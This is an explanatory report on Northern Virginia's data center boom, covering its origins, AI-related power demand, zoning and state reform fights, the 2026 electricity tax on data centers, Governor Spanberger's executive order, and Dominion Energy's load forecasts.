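# Virginia's data center fight and the national AI buildout

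## How Northern Virginia became the largest data center cluster

Northern Virginia, the suburbs across the Potomac from Washington, D.C., has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. Data centers are buildings full of servers that store and process data, and they draw electricity day and night. Since 2023, demand for artificial intelligence has raised forecasts of how much power they will need, and Virginians disagree about how many more to allow and on what terms. The Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition, an alliance of conservation and community groups, wants the state to regulate the industry. A campaign called Pause to Protect Virginia wants a temporary halt to approvals, and some legislators want a three-year halt. Governor Abigail Spanberger wants growth to continue under stricter conditions (Giella, 2026, *America's biggest data center state faces new regulation*).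 The federal government and the data center companies, whose trade association is the Data Center Coalition, want faster construction.

Dominion Energy is the electric utility for most of the cluster. PJM operates the regional grid and power market that covers Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. The State Corporation Commission (SCC) approves power lines in Virginia and decides what Dominion may charge. The SCC's *Final Order* (2025) set Dominion's base rates for 2026 and 2027.

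### From a network exchange to the cloud

The federal government was the first big customer. In the mid-twentieth century, companies that processed data for federal agencies settled near Washington to be close to them, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. The office parks that grew up as a result housed defense contractors and government computing services, and later the network companies MCI, AOL and UUNet, according to the writer Ingrid Burrington, quoted in MacFie's *Ingrid Burrington on North Virginia*.

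In 1992 engineers from several local companies connected their networks at a shared exchange called MAE-East. An exchange lets networks hand traffic to each other directly, without paying a third company to carry it, and it becomes more useful as more networks join. In 1993, according to TaoSecurity's *A Brief History of the Internet in Northern Virginia* (2015), the National Science Foundation awarded a contract that made MAE-East one of four Network Access Points. AOL, then a leading internet provider, came to Loudoun County in 1997 according to Giella, or in the early 1990s according to TaoSecurity. Giella also credits AOL's move with drawing MAE-East to the area, but the exchange started five years before the date Giella gives for the move. Equinix, which rents out space where networks interconnect, arrived later in the 1990s.

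By then the area had a strong fiber network, as well as open land and cheap, reliable electricity, which JLARC counts among the main causes of the data center growth that followed. Companies were starting to rent computing from a few very large operators, the hyperscalers, instead of running their own servers. A hyperscaler groups its data centers into cloud regions and divides each region into availability zones, separate sites that can take over if another fails. Amazon put its US East region in Northern Virginia. Stronge (2019) estimated in *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?* that by 2019 the area held 30 to 40 percent of all US availability zones. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple also run operations there, according to Data Center Frontier's *Dominion*.

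Virginia did not exempt data centers from sales and use tax on servers and related equipment until 2010, after the cluster had begun to form. The General Assembly has since widened the exemption, which became the subject of a political fight in 2026. By JLARC's count, about 90 percent of the industry uses it, and it saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Companies told JLARC that the exemption is an important factor in where they build. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but most states that compete with Virginia offer something similar. Mital Gandhi, a Loudoun resident whose firm seeks economic benefits for data centers' neighbors, told Giella that Virginia won the industry with fiber and not with the tax break. The dates support Gandhi on the cluster's origin but not on its present size, because most of the growth came while the exemption was in force. Data centers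 on Dominion's system drew 462 megawatts (MW) in 2013 and 3,584 MW in 2024, according to *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025), a presentation by the head of the utility's data center practice.

County zoning let developers build quickly. In several Loudoun districts, data centers were a by-right use, meaning county staff approved any project that met the written rules, without a vote by the elected board. Counties also had good financial reason to accommodate the industry. JLARC found that it supplied from under 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with mature markets.

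Developers still tend to build new data centers near existing ones. Nine in ten US data centers lie within five miles of another, according to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*. One cause is latency, the delay while data travels. Light in a fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. People reading e-mail wouldn't notice a delay that small, but it matters a good deal to a trading firm, or to a cloud provider that has to update copies of one database in several buildings together. Cloud providers therefore expand a region by building near their existing centers, and customers put their own servers near the cloud that holds their data. JLARC also cites Northern Virginia's many contractors, electricians and developers who know how to build data centers.

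As land and permission to build became harder to get in Northern Virginia, developers moved to counties farther south along Interstate 95. Nationally, 67 percent of the planned centers in Pew's data are in rural areas, compared with 13 percent of those now operating.

The area's early importance to the internet may also explain its best-known statistic, that 70 percent of the world's internet traffic passes through it. The claim traces back to Loudoun County's own marketing. In January 2014 the blog Photons and Electrons (2014) quoted a local newspaper article in which Buddy Rizer, the county's director of economic development, promoted an infrastructure that carried "as much as 70 percent" of the total. By 2019 the county's website had raised this to "more than 70 percent", in a passage that a contributor copied into the SIGCIS mailing-list thread *Internet traffic in northern Virginia*.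 Neither version includes a measurement. Stronge, research chief at the telecommunications data firm TeleGeography, found that only 23 percent of the world's international internet capacity connected to the United States at all, and that the Washington area had about 9 percent of the American part. Capacity is not the same as traffic, but no plausible adjustment for the difference would raise the area's share to 70 percent. Stronge allows that the claim may have been true of the much smaller networks of the late 1980s or the 1990s.

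### Whether the area is central to AI

AI companies need computing for two jobs. One is training, in which many thousands of chips build a model by working on one calculation for weeks or months, constantly exchanging results. The chips need very fast links to each other and a great deal of power in one place, but the site can be far from any city because no user is waiting for an answer. JLARC made this point in 2024 and suggested that poor rural counties with little chance of attracting ordinary data centers might compete for those used for training.

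Inference runs the finished model to answer users. Requests are largely independent of each other, so an operator can spread them over many buildings of ordinary size. It is unclear how much inference gains from being near its users. A chatbot may take several seconds to write a reply, so users would hardly notice a few hundredths of a second of network delay. Northern Virginia's stronger attraction is probably that so many companies already keep their data and software in its cloud regions and want the model close to them.

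People often describe the area as central to both AI training and inference. There seems to be no published measurement of how much of its load is AI. Utility meters record how much power is used, not what it is used for, and in September 2025 Blackwell was still recommending that forecasters monitor AI's impact, "training vs. inference". Judging roughly from the meter readings, most of the load in 2024 was probably ordinary cloud computing. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Dominion's data center customers already drew 2,767 MW that year, more than three quarters of what they drew in 2024. The load they added each year also fell, from 494 MW in 2021 to 401 MW in 2024. The evidence is limited because operators may have put AI chips into older buildings, and a shortage of power lines could have held back new connections.

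The evidence on training is better, and it comes from other states. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI campuses from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic as the largest as of November, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware alone. Colossus 2 in Memphis follows with 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is third with 824 MW. The five largest campuses by planned size are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. Epoch AI also tracks the record for computing capacity in a separate series, and none of the recent record holders it names is in Virginia. That record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

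JLARC's 2024 survey put Virginia's larger campuses at 200 MW or more, and still growing. With an allowance for cooling, New Carlisle could draw about 1,240 MW. That is close to a third of what all of Dominion's data center customers together drew at their 2025 peak. Blackwell (2026) gave that peak as 4 gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW each) in a letter to PJM.

Epoch AI's list is strong evidence that the most advanced models do not depend on Northern Virginia for their training. It does not rule out training there, because it concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach about 100 MW, so it would miss many of the older buildings around Ashburn. The big campuses elsewhere can also run inference. Northern Virginia matters more for cloud services and inference than for training, but the evidence on inference is indirect because it is based on where cloud customers are, not on a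 count of AI requests.

### How large the cluster is now

According to JLARC, Northern Virginia has 13 percent of the world's reported data center capacity, more than twice as much as Beijing, the next largest market. Loudoun County has about half of Virginia's data center industry, and Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties together have 80 percent.

The more precise figures seem to contradict each other, mostly because their compilers measured different things. Pew took its count from a commercial directory, Data Center Map. *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (JoJack, 2026) reports a count of 451 centers, with 3,583 MW, from a chart in Blackwell's 2025 testimony. A third count comes from *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), by a Harvard-led team whose study appeared in *Nature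 Sustainability* in November.

| Figure | What it covers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 centers operating, 287 planned | Directory listings for all of Virginia | February 2026 | Pew Research Center |
| 451 centers, 3,583 MW | Dominion's chart; the power figure is for its own customers | 2024 | JoJack |
| About 340 buildings on 150 sites, 5,050 MW | All of Virginia; the power figure is a forecast peak for Dominion and three electric cooperatives | 2024 | JLARC |
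| 142 centers, about 21 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year | Hyperscale centers only | May 2024 to April 2025 | Guidi and colleagues |

The drop from 451 data centers in 2024 to 398 in 2026 probably reflects whether each compiler counted buildings or whole campuses, not closures, since Virginia was in a building boom. News outlets have also repeated older figures as current, as SWVA Today did in June 2026 with 451 centers and 3,583 MW. That power figure nearly matches the 3,584 MW that Blackwell's slides give for Dominion's own territory, so it leaves out the cooperatives, which also supply data centers. JLARC's 5,050 MW includes the cooperatives but rests on a forecast that the utilities made in August 2023.

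The Harvard-led team, Guidi and colleagues, estimated energy use over a year, while the utility figures measure power at a given moment. The team identified 403 hyperscale centers nationwide, checked them against satellite images, and assumed in their central case that each draws 58 percent of its capacity on average. On that assumption, Virginia's centers use 21 TWh, about a quarter of the team's national total. Their lowest and highest assumptions, 48 and 70 percent, give roughly 17 and 25 TWh for the state. Blackwell's slides put the industry's load factor, its average draw as a share of its peak, at about 90 percent. At that rate, Dominion's 3,584 MW comes to about 28 TWh a year. The two results are compatible because Guidi and colleagues left out smaller centers and estimate that they captured only 56 to 82 percent of hyperscale use nationwide.

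Comparisons with households are best ignored because they assume different amounts of power per home. JLARC equates 5,050 MW with 2 million Virginia households, while SWVA Today equates 3,583 MW with nearly 896,000 homes, which works out to about 60 percent more power per home than JLARC's figure.

The claim that data centers use about 31 percent of Virginia's electricity has no clear source. The closest documented figure is 27 percent, which is a share of Dominion's sales in Virginia, not of all the electricity the state uses. Dominion's chief executive, Robert Blue, gave that figure at a conference covered in *US utility Dominion expects data-center demand to double by 2039* (Hampton, 2025). Data centers' electricity use is clearly rising, though. Commercial electricity sales in Virginia rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, more than in any state except Texas, and *Commercial electricity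 sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (EIA, 2026) attributes most of the rise to the industry.

### Loudoun ends by-right approval

This growth brought data centers close to people's homes. A third of Virginia's data centers are now near residential areas, according to JLARC, which blames inadequate planning and zoning. Some local ordinances did not treat data centers as an industrial use. A project with by-right approval could go ahead without a hearing where neighbors could object or a vote where supervisors could refuse it.

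On March 18, 2025, Loudoun's Board of Supervisors voted 7–2 to end by-right approval for data centers. Developers now need a special exception. McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles* describes this as a legislative process, with staff review and public hearings before the planning commission and the board. The rule applies in three industrial zoning districts, as Loudoun County's *Phase 1* project plan states. Neighboring Prince William County began a similar change in March 2026, according to Venable's *Prince William County Moves to Eliminate By-Right Data Center Development* (2026).

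The Loudoun supervisors voted more narrowly, 5–4, to exempt certain applications that developers had filed before February 12, 2025. The board's new power to refuse projects therefore applies mainly to those that were not yet in the queue. At the time, the county had 22 data center applications under review and 46 million square feet under construction or with a building permit, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia axe by-right data centers*. County staff counted another 61.5 million square feet of potential development, nearly as much floor space as JLARC had found in the entire state a few months before.

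## What reformers, the governor and the industry want

A county that ends by-right approval gains the power to refuse a data center. The Reform Coalition wants the state to have a say too, because much of a data center's cost falls outside the county that approves it.

### The Reform Coalition's case for state oversight

The Piedmont Environmental Council (PEC), a conservation group in Warrenton, Virginia, does much of the coalition's organizing. It employs the campaign coordinator, and its director of land use, Julie Bolthouse, is a co-chair. The coalition has more than 50 member organizations, according to PEC's *Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition in Richmond February 9th* (2026). PEC's *Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition* (2025) lists the American Battlefield Trust, the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter, the Rappahannock Tribe and many local campaigns, such as the Coalition to Protect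 Prince William County, among the members.

PEC's *2026 Data Center Reform Legislation* sets out the four pillars of the coalition's program. State oversight would add an SCC review to the existing local one. Ratepayer protection would keep households and other businesses from paying for power plants and lines that data centers need. Transparency would require operators to report their energy use, water use and emissions. Mitigation would require cleaner power and better efficiency, or offsets for damage to land and water. PEC also puts the sales tax exemption under mitigation, and wants the state to reduce or abolish it, or to tax data centers in some other way. The coalition's handout, *Four Pillars of Data Center Reform for the 2026 General Assembly*, asks for less on the exemption, which would depend on much higher standards for clean energy and efficiency.

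Supporters of state oversight argue that a county board has more reason to consider a data center's local benefits than its effects elsewhere. The county collects property tax from the data center, but the electricity comes over lines that cross other counties and from power plants that the utility's other customers may help pay for. The water may come from a river that also supplies people downstream. Boards also decide one application at a time, so each project can look acceptable even if all of them together strain the grid or the river. In *A Renewed Call to Pass Data Center Reform Legislation*, Bolthouse wrote that localities had approved huge campuses without any state review of their effects on the grid and customers.

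Virginia's data centers hold air permits for more than 13,000 backup generators, according to Virginia Conservation Network's *Data Center Siting & Transparency*. The state issues these as minor permits, which do not require a public hearing. The coalition's water figures are less certain. The Potomac Conservancy, a member, cites a projection that data centers could use 33 percent of the Potomac basin's water, but that figure is an advocate's summary of a high-end possibility.

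PEC's "keystone" bill in the 2026 session would have created the state review that Virginia lacks. HB155, by Delegate Josh Thomas of Prince William, and its Senate companion, SB619, would have required an SCC certificate for any new facility that needs more than 25 MW. The SCC would have considered whether the grid had enough power and lines for the project, and whether the project would raise other customers' bills or harm the environment or public health, and it could have set conditions. The developer would have had to secure energy storage, build zero-carbon generation or present a plan to cut demand, according to Cardinal News (2026). Thomas said the bill would put "an adult in the room". Virginia's larger campuses already drew 200 MW or more in 2024, so few big projects would have been exempt.

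Opponents of reform mainly argued that data centers are not the state's business. Glenn Youngkin, the Republican governor until January 2026, wanted localities to control them, and in 2025 he vetoed a bill that would have made developers study their projects' effects on the surroundings. Democrats then won the governorship and more seats in the House of Delegates, and reformers expected to do better. The House still killed HB155, as PEC reported on February 11 in *General Assembly Leadership Appears Once Again Unwilling to Advance Data Center Reform* (2026). SB619 failed later.

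HB1515, by Delegate Irene Shin of Fairfax, would have stopped new approvals until the grid had connected every project already approved locally, or until 2028, whichever came first. A House subcommittee carried it over to the 2027 session, according to Cardinal News. The table shows what happened to the main bills, according to Virginia Conservation Network's *Bill of the Day* (2026), which lists HB1515 as defeated.

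| 2026 bills | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HB155, SB619 | SCC certificate above 25 MW | Defeated |
| HB1515 | Pause approvals until the grid catches up | Defeated (carried over to 2027) |
| HB897, SB465 | Tie the sales tax exemption to clean energy and efficiency | Defeated |
| HB658, SB339 | Direct the SCC to consider transmission costs from data centers | Defeated |
| HB153, SB94 | Noise studies near homes and schools; localities may also require studies of water, farmland and historic sites | Signed |
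| HB284, SB371 | Programs under which data centers can reduce demand on the grid | Signed |
| HB507 | Limits on polluting backup generators | Signed |
| HB892 | Investigation of utilities' demand projections | Signed |

The new laws give counties and regulators better information and make some equipment cleaner. None of them lets the state refuse a project because of its regional effects.

Reformers say that voters want stricter data center rules than the legislature does, and a Christopher Newport University poll from early 2026 partly supports this. Cardinal News reported that 81 percent of Virginians wanted a law requiring noise studies near homes and schools, and 63 percent favored site assessments that cover water, the grid and carbon emissions. Those questions were about conditions on new data centers, so the answers do not show majority support for an SCC veto or a moratorium.

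### The Digital Gateway

The largest local fight was over the Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for 22 million square feet of data centers in Gainesville. That is about a third of the floor space JLARC found in all of Virginia in 2024. The site covered 2,100 acres next to Manassas National Battlefield Park, according to *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center* (Soisson, 2026).

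Landowners who wanted to sell to data center developers approached members of the county board in late 2020. The board changed the county's comprehensive plan to allow the project in November 2022, and rezoned the land in December 2023 for two developers, QTS and Compass Datacenters. Supporters expected billions of dollars of investment and perhaps hundreds of millions in tax revenue. Opponents objected to large buildings beside a battlefield, and to the substations, power lines and construction traffic they would bring. The Virginia Court of Appeals later voided the rezonings in a case about whether the county had given proper public notice, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026).

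QTS appealed to the Virginia Supreme Court but withdrew the appeal in July 2026. Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026) describes the withdrawal as the end of the project. The court left the 2022 change to the comprehensive plan in place, so the county's official plan for the area still provides for data centers, but a developer trying again would need a new rezoning. On September 22, 2026, the county board voted unanimously to end by-right approval of data centers, as Lewis and Yurrita (2026) reported in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

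The Digital Gateway complicates the Reform Coalition's case for new state powers, because opponents stopped the project without them. But they won because the county failed to give proper notice. If it had, the rezonings would probably have survived this challenge, regardless of how the project affected the regional grid.

### A three-year halt

Two Democratic senators, Russet Perry of Loudoun and Danica Roem of Prince William, have filed SB 843, a broader version of the pause, for the session that opens in January 2027. The bill would stop localities, the Department of Environmental Quality and the SCC from approving data centers between July 2027 and July 2030. It would also block distribution lines, on-site power and related projects that serve only data centers, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026).

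The local part of the ban covers rezonings, special-use permits, site plans and plans of development, as Scott (2026) explains in *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia*. Site plans matter because even by-right projects need one, so the bill could stop projects that require no public vote, including some that Loudoun exempted in 2025. Data centers already operating could keep running.

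The three years are meant to let Virginia plan for the effects on the grid, transmission lines and customers' bills, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026). The logic is much like HB1515's. If counties keep approving projects while the state plans, the plan will be out of date before anyone can apply it, and an approval is very hard to withdraw once a company has spent money on the project. Hundreds of people rallied in Richmond on October 24 to call for a moratorium, according to Nwoko's *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers* (2026).

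These campaigners and the Reform Coalition overlap. Roem spoke at the coalition's lobby day in February, PEC was disappointed to lose HB1515, and Bolthouse has said that Virginia needs to "pause and plan". They differ mostly in what they would settle for. A reformer might accept continued building if the SCC could review each large project, while SB 843 would stop approvals even for projects that had their own power and did little harm.

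That bluntness is also the main objection to the halt. Joe Luppino-Esposito, a Loudoun resident who works for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which fights government regulation in court, told Giella that residents have valid concerns about noise, pollution and bills. But he asked whether new rules would improve anyone's life or just slow data centers down. The halt would also begin more than eight months after Perry announced it, and developers could use that time to rush their applications through.

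### The business case and the cost of the exemption

The industry's allies made their fullest case in March 2026, when the state Senate proposed ending the sales tax exemption. The Virginia Chamber of Commerce's *Virginia Businesses and Business Leaders Urge General Assembly to Protect State’s Economy* (2026) summarizes a letter against the proposal signed by more than 50 businesses and business groups. The signers cited JLARC's estimate that data centers add $9.1 billion a year to Virginia's GDP and support 74,000 jobs, which pay $5.5 billion. They added that, according to the state tax department, the industry had invested $80 billion in two years and generated $5.3 billion in state and local taxes.

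Companies that use the exemption have signed agreements with the state that run through 2035 and require them to invest and hire. The Senate's plan would have ended those agreements in nine months, and the signers also warned that this would make other businesses wonder whether Virginia keeps its promises. This is perhaps their best argument, because it holds even if the exemption was a bad deal.

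Critics reply that the exemption costs too much for what it brings. PEC puts the waived taxes at $1.6 billion in 2025. Giella cites state data showing a cost of nearly $2 billion and only 1,610 new jobs, or roughly $1.2 million per job. That job count does not really conflict with JLARC's estimate of 74,000, which covers all the employment the industry supports, including construction crews and suppliers. The lower figure seems to count only new jobs over a limited period, so it leaves out most of the work data centers create, but it is closer to what a finished building adds to the permanent workforce.

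A better test is whether the exemption brings in more tax than it gives away. The chamber says it does, by $2.1 billion. If that covers the same two years as the $5.3 billion in taxes, the state waived about $3.2 billion, or $1.6 billion a year, which matches PEC's figure. So the two sides seem to agree on the cost but disagree about how much of the industry would have come to Virginia anyway. Without the exemption, the same data centers would have paid about $8.5 billion. On these figures, the exemption loses money only if more than about 62 percent of the industry would have come without it, because that share would have paid the same $5.3 billion. The chamber cites a JLARC finding that 90 to 100 percent of the investment would not have come without the exemption.

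This rough calculation assumes that tax revenue rises in proportion to investment, and it ignores what governments spend on roads and services for data centers. It also combines state and local taxes. The property tax goes to the counties, while most of the waived sales tax would have gone to the state, so the state budget can lose money even if Virginia as a whole gains.

### The 2026 budget and the electricity tax

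Ending the exemption would have raised $1 billion for the state in the first year and $1.1 billion in the second, according to budget amendments that Roem submitted. Whiteford's *Virginia Data Center Tax Reform* reported that the House and Senate budgets were still more than $1 billion apart in April. The two chambers passed a compromise on June 22, and Spanberger signed it on June 30, according to Whiteford's *Virginia Enacts Energy Consumption Tax on Data Centers* (2026).

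The compromise kept the exemption, although some reports, including Giella's, wrongly state that Spanberger ended it. The budget added a tax of $0.011 on each kilowatt-hour that data centers use, starting July 1, 2026. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) explains that the tax also applies to electricity that data centers generate themselves, so a company can't avoid it by installing its own gas turbines. The state refunds whatever it collects above $600 million a year, in proportion to what each operator paid. The tax expires on June 30, 2028, unless the legislature extends it.

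At $0.011 per kilowatt-hour, the tax reaches its $600 million cap when data centers use about 54.5 TWh in a year, an average draw of about 6.2 GW. Dominion's data center customers peaked at 4 GW in 2025. If they averaged 90 percent of that, they would use about 31.5 TWh a year and owe about $350 million. On the same assumption, JLARC's statewide figure of 5,050 MW would yield about $440 million. The state will therefore probably collect less than the cap at first, although the load is growing. Once revenue reaches the cap, further growth adds no revenue, and the average tax per kilowatt-hour falls. Even at the cap, the tax recovers well under half of the $1.6 billion that the exemption cost in 2025.

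Business groups got what they most wanted. Data Center Frontier's *Navigating Virginia's Data Center Boom* noted that the deal avoided an abrupt repeal but added a substantial operating cost, and Williams Mullen warned that the tax could affect decisions about expansion. The deal was a partial success for reformers. PEC had named a data center tax as one acceptable form of mitigation, but the tax is the same for clean and dirty power, and bills to attach clean-energy standards to the exemption had failed. In the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Spanberger Highlights First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Energy Consumption Tax* (2026), Spanberger described the tax as a way to make data centers "pay their fair share", to be followed by standards for water and backup power.

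### Spanberger's conditions for growth

Governor Spanberger believes Virginia can set demanding terms because companies want to build there, and that it would lose this influence if it refused them. In July she called bans "walking away from the table" and defended the industry's importance to the economy and national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spanberger draws a hard line on data center bans* (2026).

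On September 18, Spanberger set out her terms in *Executive Order 22* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026) under five headings: openness with communities, environmental protection, affordability, clean energy and a reliable grid, and good jobs. The order's affordability aim is ambitious, since it holds that data center growth should lower other customers' energy costs, not merely avoid raising them. The order puts the state's chief energy officer in charge and requires a guide for local governments by mid-January 2027, with model questions about a project's power, water, noise and generators.

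Parts of the order took effect immediately. State agencies may no longer sign non-disclosure agreements that hide material facts about a proposed data center, such as its public incentives or expected power demand. New projects of 25 MW or more no longer get faster permits or state help with site preparation. Agencies must also review the combined effects of backup generators, speed up noise rules and identify areas where water for cooling is scarce, according to All Virginia News' *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026). The generator review closely matches one of the Reform Coalition's complaints. But the order does not bind local governments, which often negotiate with developers themselves, and it does not expressly cancel any approval. Separately, the SCC has required data centers and other large customers to pay for certain new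 transmission projects, as the administration had urged, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure*.

Reformers welcomed the order, with reservations. A notice from the governor's office, listed by Newsroom America, reports that environmental leaders called the order the strongest data center action in the state's history, though the office had good reason to select favorable comments. On the Democratic blog Blue Virginia, lowkell's *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives"* (2026) called the order excellent overall but noted that it lacks the pause many people want. The Southwest Virginia Data Center Transparency Alliance, which opposes a proposed Google campus in Botetourt County, complained that the order does not address projects already under way, and asked for a special session and a moratorium.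 Within a month, legislators who shared that view had filed moratorium bills, according to Virginia Mercury's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026).

Spanberger and Democratic leaders presented their 2027 agenda on November 10. It would extend the ban on non-disclosure agreements to local governments and end by-right approval statewide for data centers using more than 25 MW. It would also restrict evaporative cooling where water is scarce and shift more transmission costs to the companies, according to Schmidt and Heckt (2026), in *Spanberger, Va. Democrats pitch medical debt relief, data center limits for 2027*.

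The governor's plan has the same 25 MW threshold as HB155, but it requires a vote by the locality, whereas HB155 would have had the SCC review each large project. This is consistent with a statement from Spanberger's office early in the year that local leaders know their communities best. A local vote would give residents a hearing in counties that still have by-right approval. It would not make a county board consider its neighbors' power lines or water supplies, which is why the coalition wanted state oversight.

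The agenda's effect depends largely on wording that legislators had not yet filed when Schmidt and Heckt wrote. It would require local approval "regardless of prior project approvals". If the final law applies to projects that already have permission, it could reopen some of the development that Loudoun exempted in 2025. If it applies only to new applications, it will mainly affect counties where the industry is just arriving, because Loudoun and Prince William have already ended by-right approval.

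## How much electricity demand will come, and who pays for it

Spanberger's executive order holds that data centers should lower other customers' energy costs, while the Reform Coalition fears that they will raise them. Who is right depends partly on how much power the industry will use. Utilities have to estimate this years ahead, because a large power plant or transmission line usually takes longer to build than a data center. Customers may pay for equipment that nobody needs if the estimate is too high, and the grid runs short of power if it is too low.

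### How reservations become a forecast

Developers reserve power from Dominion in stages. A developer uses an engineering letter of authorization to ask Dominion to start designing the connection. A construction letter lets Dominion build it, and a developer who then withdraws must repay what Dominion has spent. An electric service agreement is the contract for the power itself. The table's 2025 figures come from Blackwell's slides. *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* (DiGangi, 2026) reports the 2026 figures, which Dominion's chief financial officer, Steven Ridge, gave investors.

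| Stage | July 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric service agreements | 9.8 GW | Over 12 GW |
| Construction letters | 7.1 GW | Just under 43 GW, including engineering letters |
| Engineering letters | 30.1 GW | Included above |
| Total | 47.0 GW | 54.9 GW |

News reports tend to cite the total capacity that data centers have requested. In November 2025, for instance, Trellis' *What Spanberger’s win in Virginia means for the data center-energy debate* (2025) reported requests of more than 40 GW, double Dominion's peak demand. Dominion expects to deliver far less. In September 2025, when developers had reserved 47 GW, the utility forecast that data centers would draw 7 GW in 2030 and 17.6 GW in 2046, the latter little more than a third of the reserved capacity.

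Dominion bases its forecast mainly on meter readings rather than the reservations. Its analysts model the seven largest or fastest-growing customers individually and the rest as a group. For each, they either extend past growth along a straight line or curve, or fit a projection to what they know of the company's plans. They check the results against customers' own forecasts, then average their results with a lower estimate based on the industry as a whole. The forecast depends heavily on a few companies, since seven of Dominion's 54 data center customers accounted for 72 percent of demand in 2025.

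The last step is to convert billing demand, which adds up each customer's own peak, into coincident demand, the amount all customers draw at the same moment. Dominion sends that figure to PJM, which reviews such requests from utilities across its region and adds the load it accepts to its forecast for ordinary customers. In August 2026, PJM estimated that data center demand in the region could grow by 70 GW by 2038, according to Howland (2026), *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. Dominion's reservations equal more than three quarters of that, though it is one of many utilities in the region.

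### Why the forecasts can be wrong

Reserving power costs little compared with building a data center, and developers have good reason to ask for too much. Many are colocation companies, which build data centers and rent out the space. If three of them each reserve 200 MW in the hope of winning the same tenant, Dominion counts 600 MW of demand when there is only 200 MW. A developer may also apply to utilities in several states for a project it will build only once. Finished buildings also fill slowly. Blackwell's slides give three to five years for cloud companies and five to seven for colocation companies, and some sites never use all the power they reserved.

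These discounts multiply. In a hypothetical case, developers reserve 10,000 MW and build 40 percent of it, and the finished data centers draw 60 percent of their reserved capacity. The actual load is 2,400 MW, less than a quarter of the amount reserved. If developers instead build 60 percent and the data centers draw 80 percent of their reserved capacity, the load is 4,800 MW. These two fairly modest changes in the assumptions double the number of power plants needed to supply the data centers.

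The actual figures for Dominion's firmest contracts are in the same range. Blackwell's slides show 8,115 MW under electric service agreements for 2024. Data centers drew 3,584 MW that year, or 44 percent of the contracted amount. That share could rise, because some of the buildings are still filling up.

Forecasts can be too low for less obvious reasons. If a shortage of power lines limited past connections, a trend based on meter readings will understate demand. New companies have no meter readings, and the slides include a warning that "the more customers modeled, the higher the forecast". Operators can also increase demand in a building the utility thought was full by replacing ordinary servers with AI chips that draw much more power.

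Dominion's forecasts have little track record. In September 2025, it forecast 4,149 MW of billing demand for the year, and its data centers reached a coincident peak of about 4 GW. The figures are close, but most of the year was over when Dominion made the forecast. The years to 2030 will be a better test. Dominion expects to add an average of 568 MW a year from 2025 to 2030, compared with 444 MW a year from 2021 to 2024. That would be its fastest growth on record, but far slower than 54.9 GW of reservations would suggest.

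JLARC's 2024 study projected that Virginia's total power demand would double within ten years if the grid could supply it. That would take growth of about 7 percent a year. Data centers' load on Dominion's system grew by nearly 13 percent in 2024, but data centers made up only about a quarter of Dominion's sales, so they added roughly 3 percent to its total. Growth would have to speed up a good deal to match the projection, though grid limits may be holding it back.

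Virginia has begun to check the forecasts through the investigation that HB892 requires. In March, Governor Spanberger ordered the state's chief energy officer to press PJM for more open forecasts, to reduce the risk of "speculative or duplicative projects" (Governor of Virginia, *Establishing the Role of Chief Energy Officer*, 2026). PJM staff have suggested the more direct step of having large customers post financial security for the capacity they plan to buy, according to Utility Dive, an energy news site. This would discourage developers from reserving the same power twice.

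### New power plants and lines

A regulated utility recovers the cost of what it builds from its customers over several decades, plus a profit the SCC allows. A data center raises other customers' bills if it pays less than the cost it adds. That cost can come from new power plants, new lines or higher prices in PJM's capacity auction.

Dominion's long-range plan of October 2026 includes nearly 9 GW of new gas plants, more than all the gas plants it now has in Virginia, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026). If the data centers that would help pay for these plants don't come, households and other businesses could be left with the cost. Spanberger's 2026 energy plan keeps Virginia's climate law, according to Canary Media's *Virginia’s new energy plan*, and that law generally requires Dominion to stop burning fossil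 fuels for power by 2045. A gas plant that opened in 2032 would therefore have thirteen years to recover its cost, unless regulators let it run longer.

Even data centers that arrive on schedule can make power more expensive for everyone. When the new plants built to serve them cost more than old ones, the average cost of supply rises. If all customers pay that average, households pay more even though data centers pay the same rate as everyone else.

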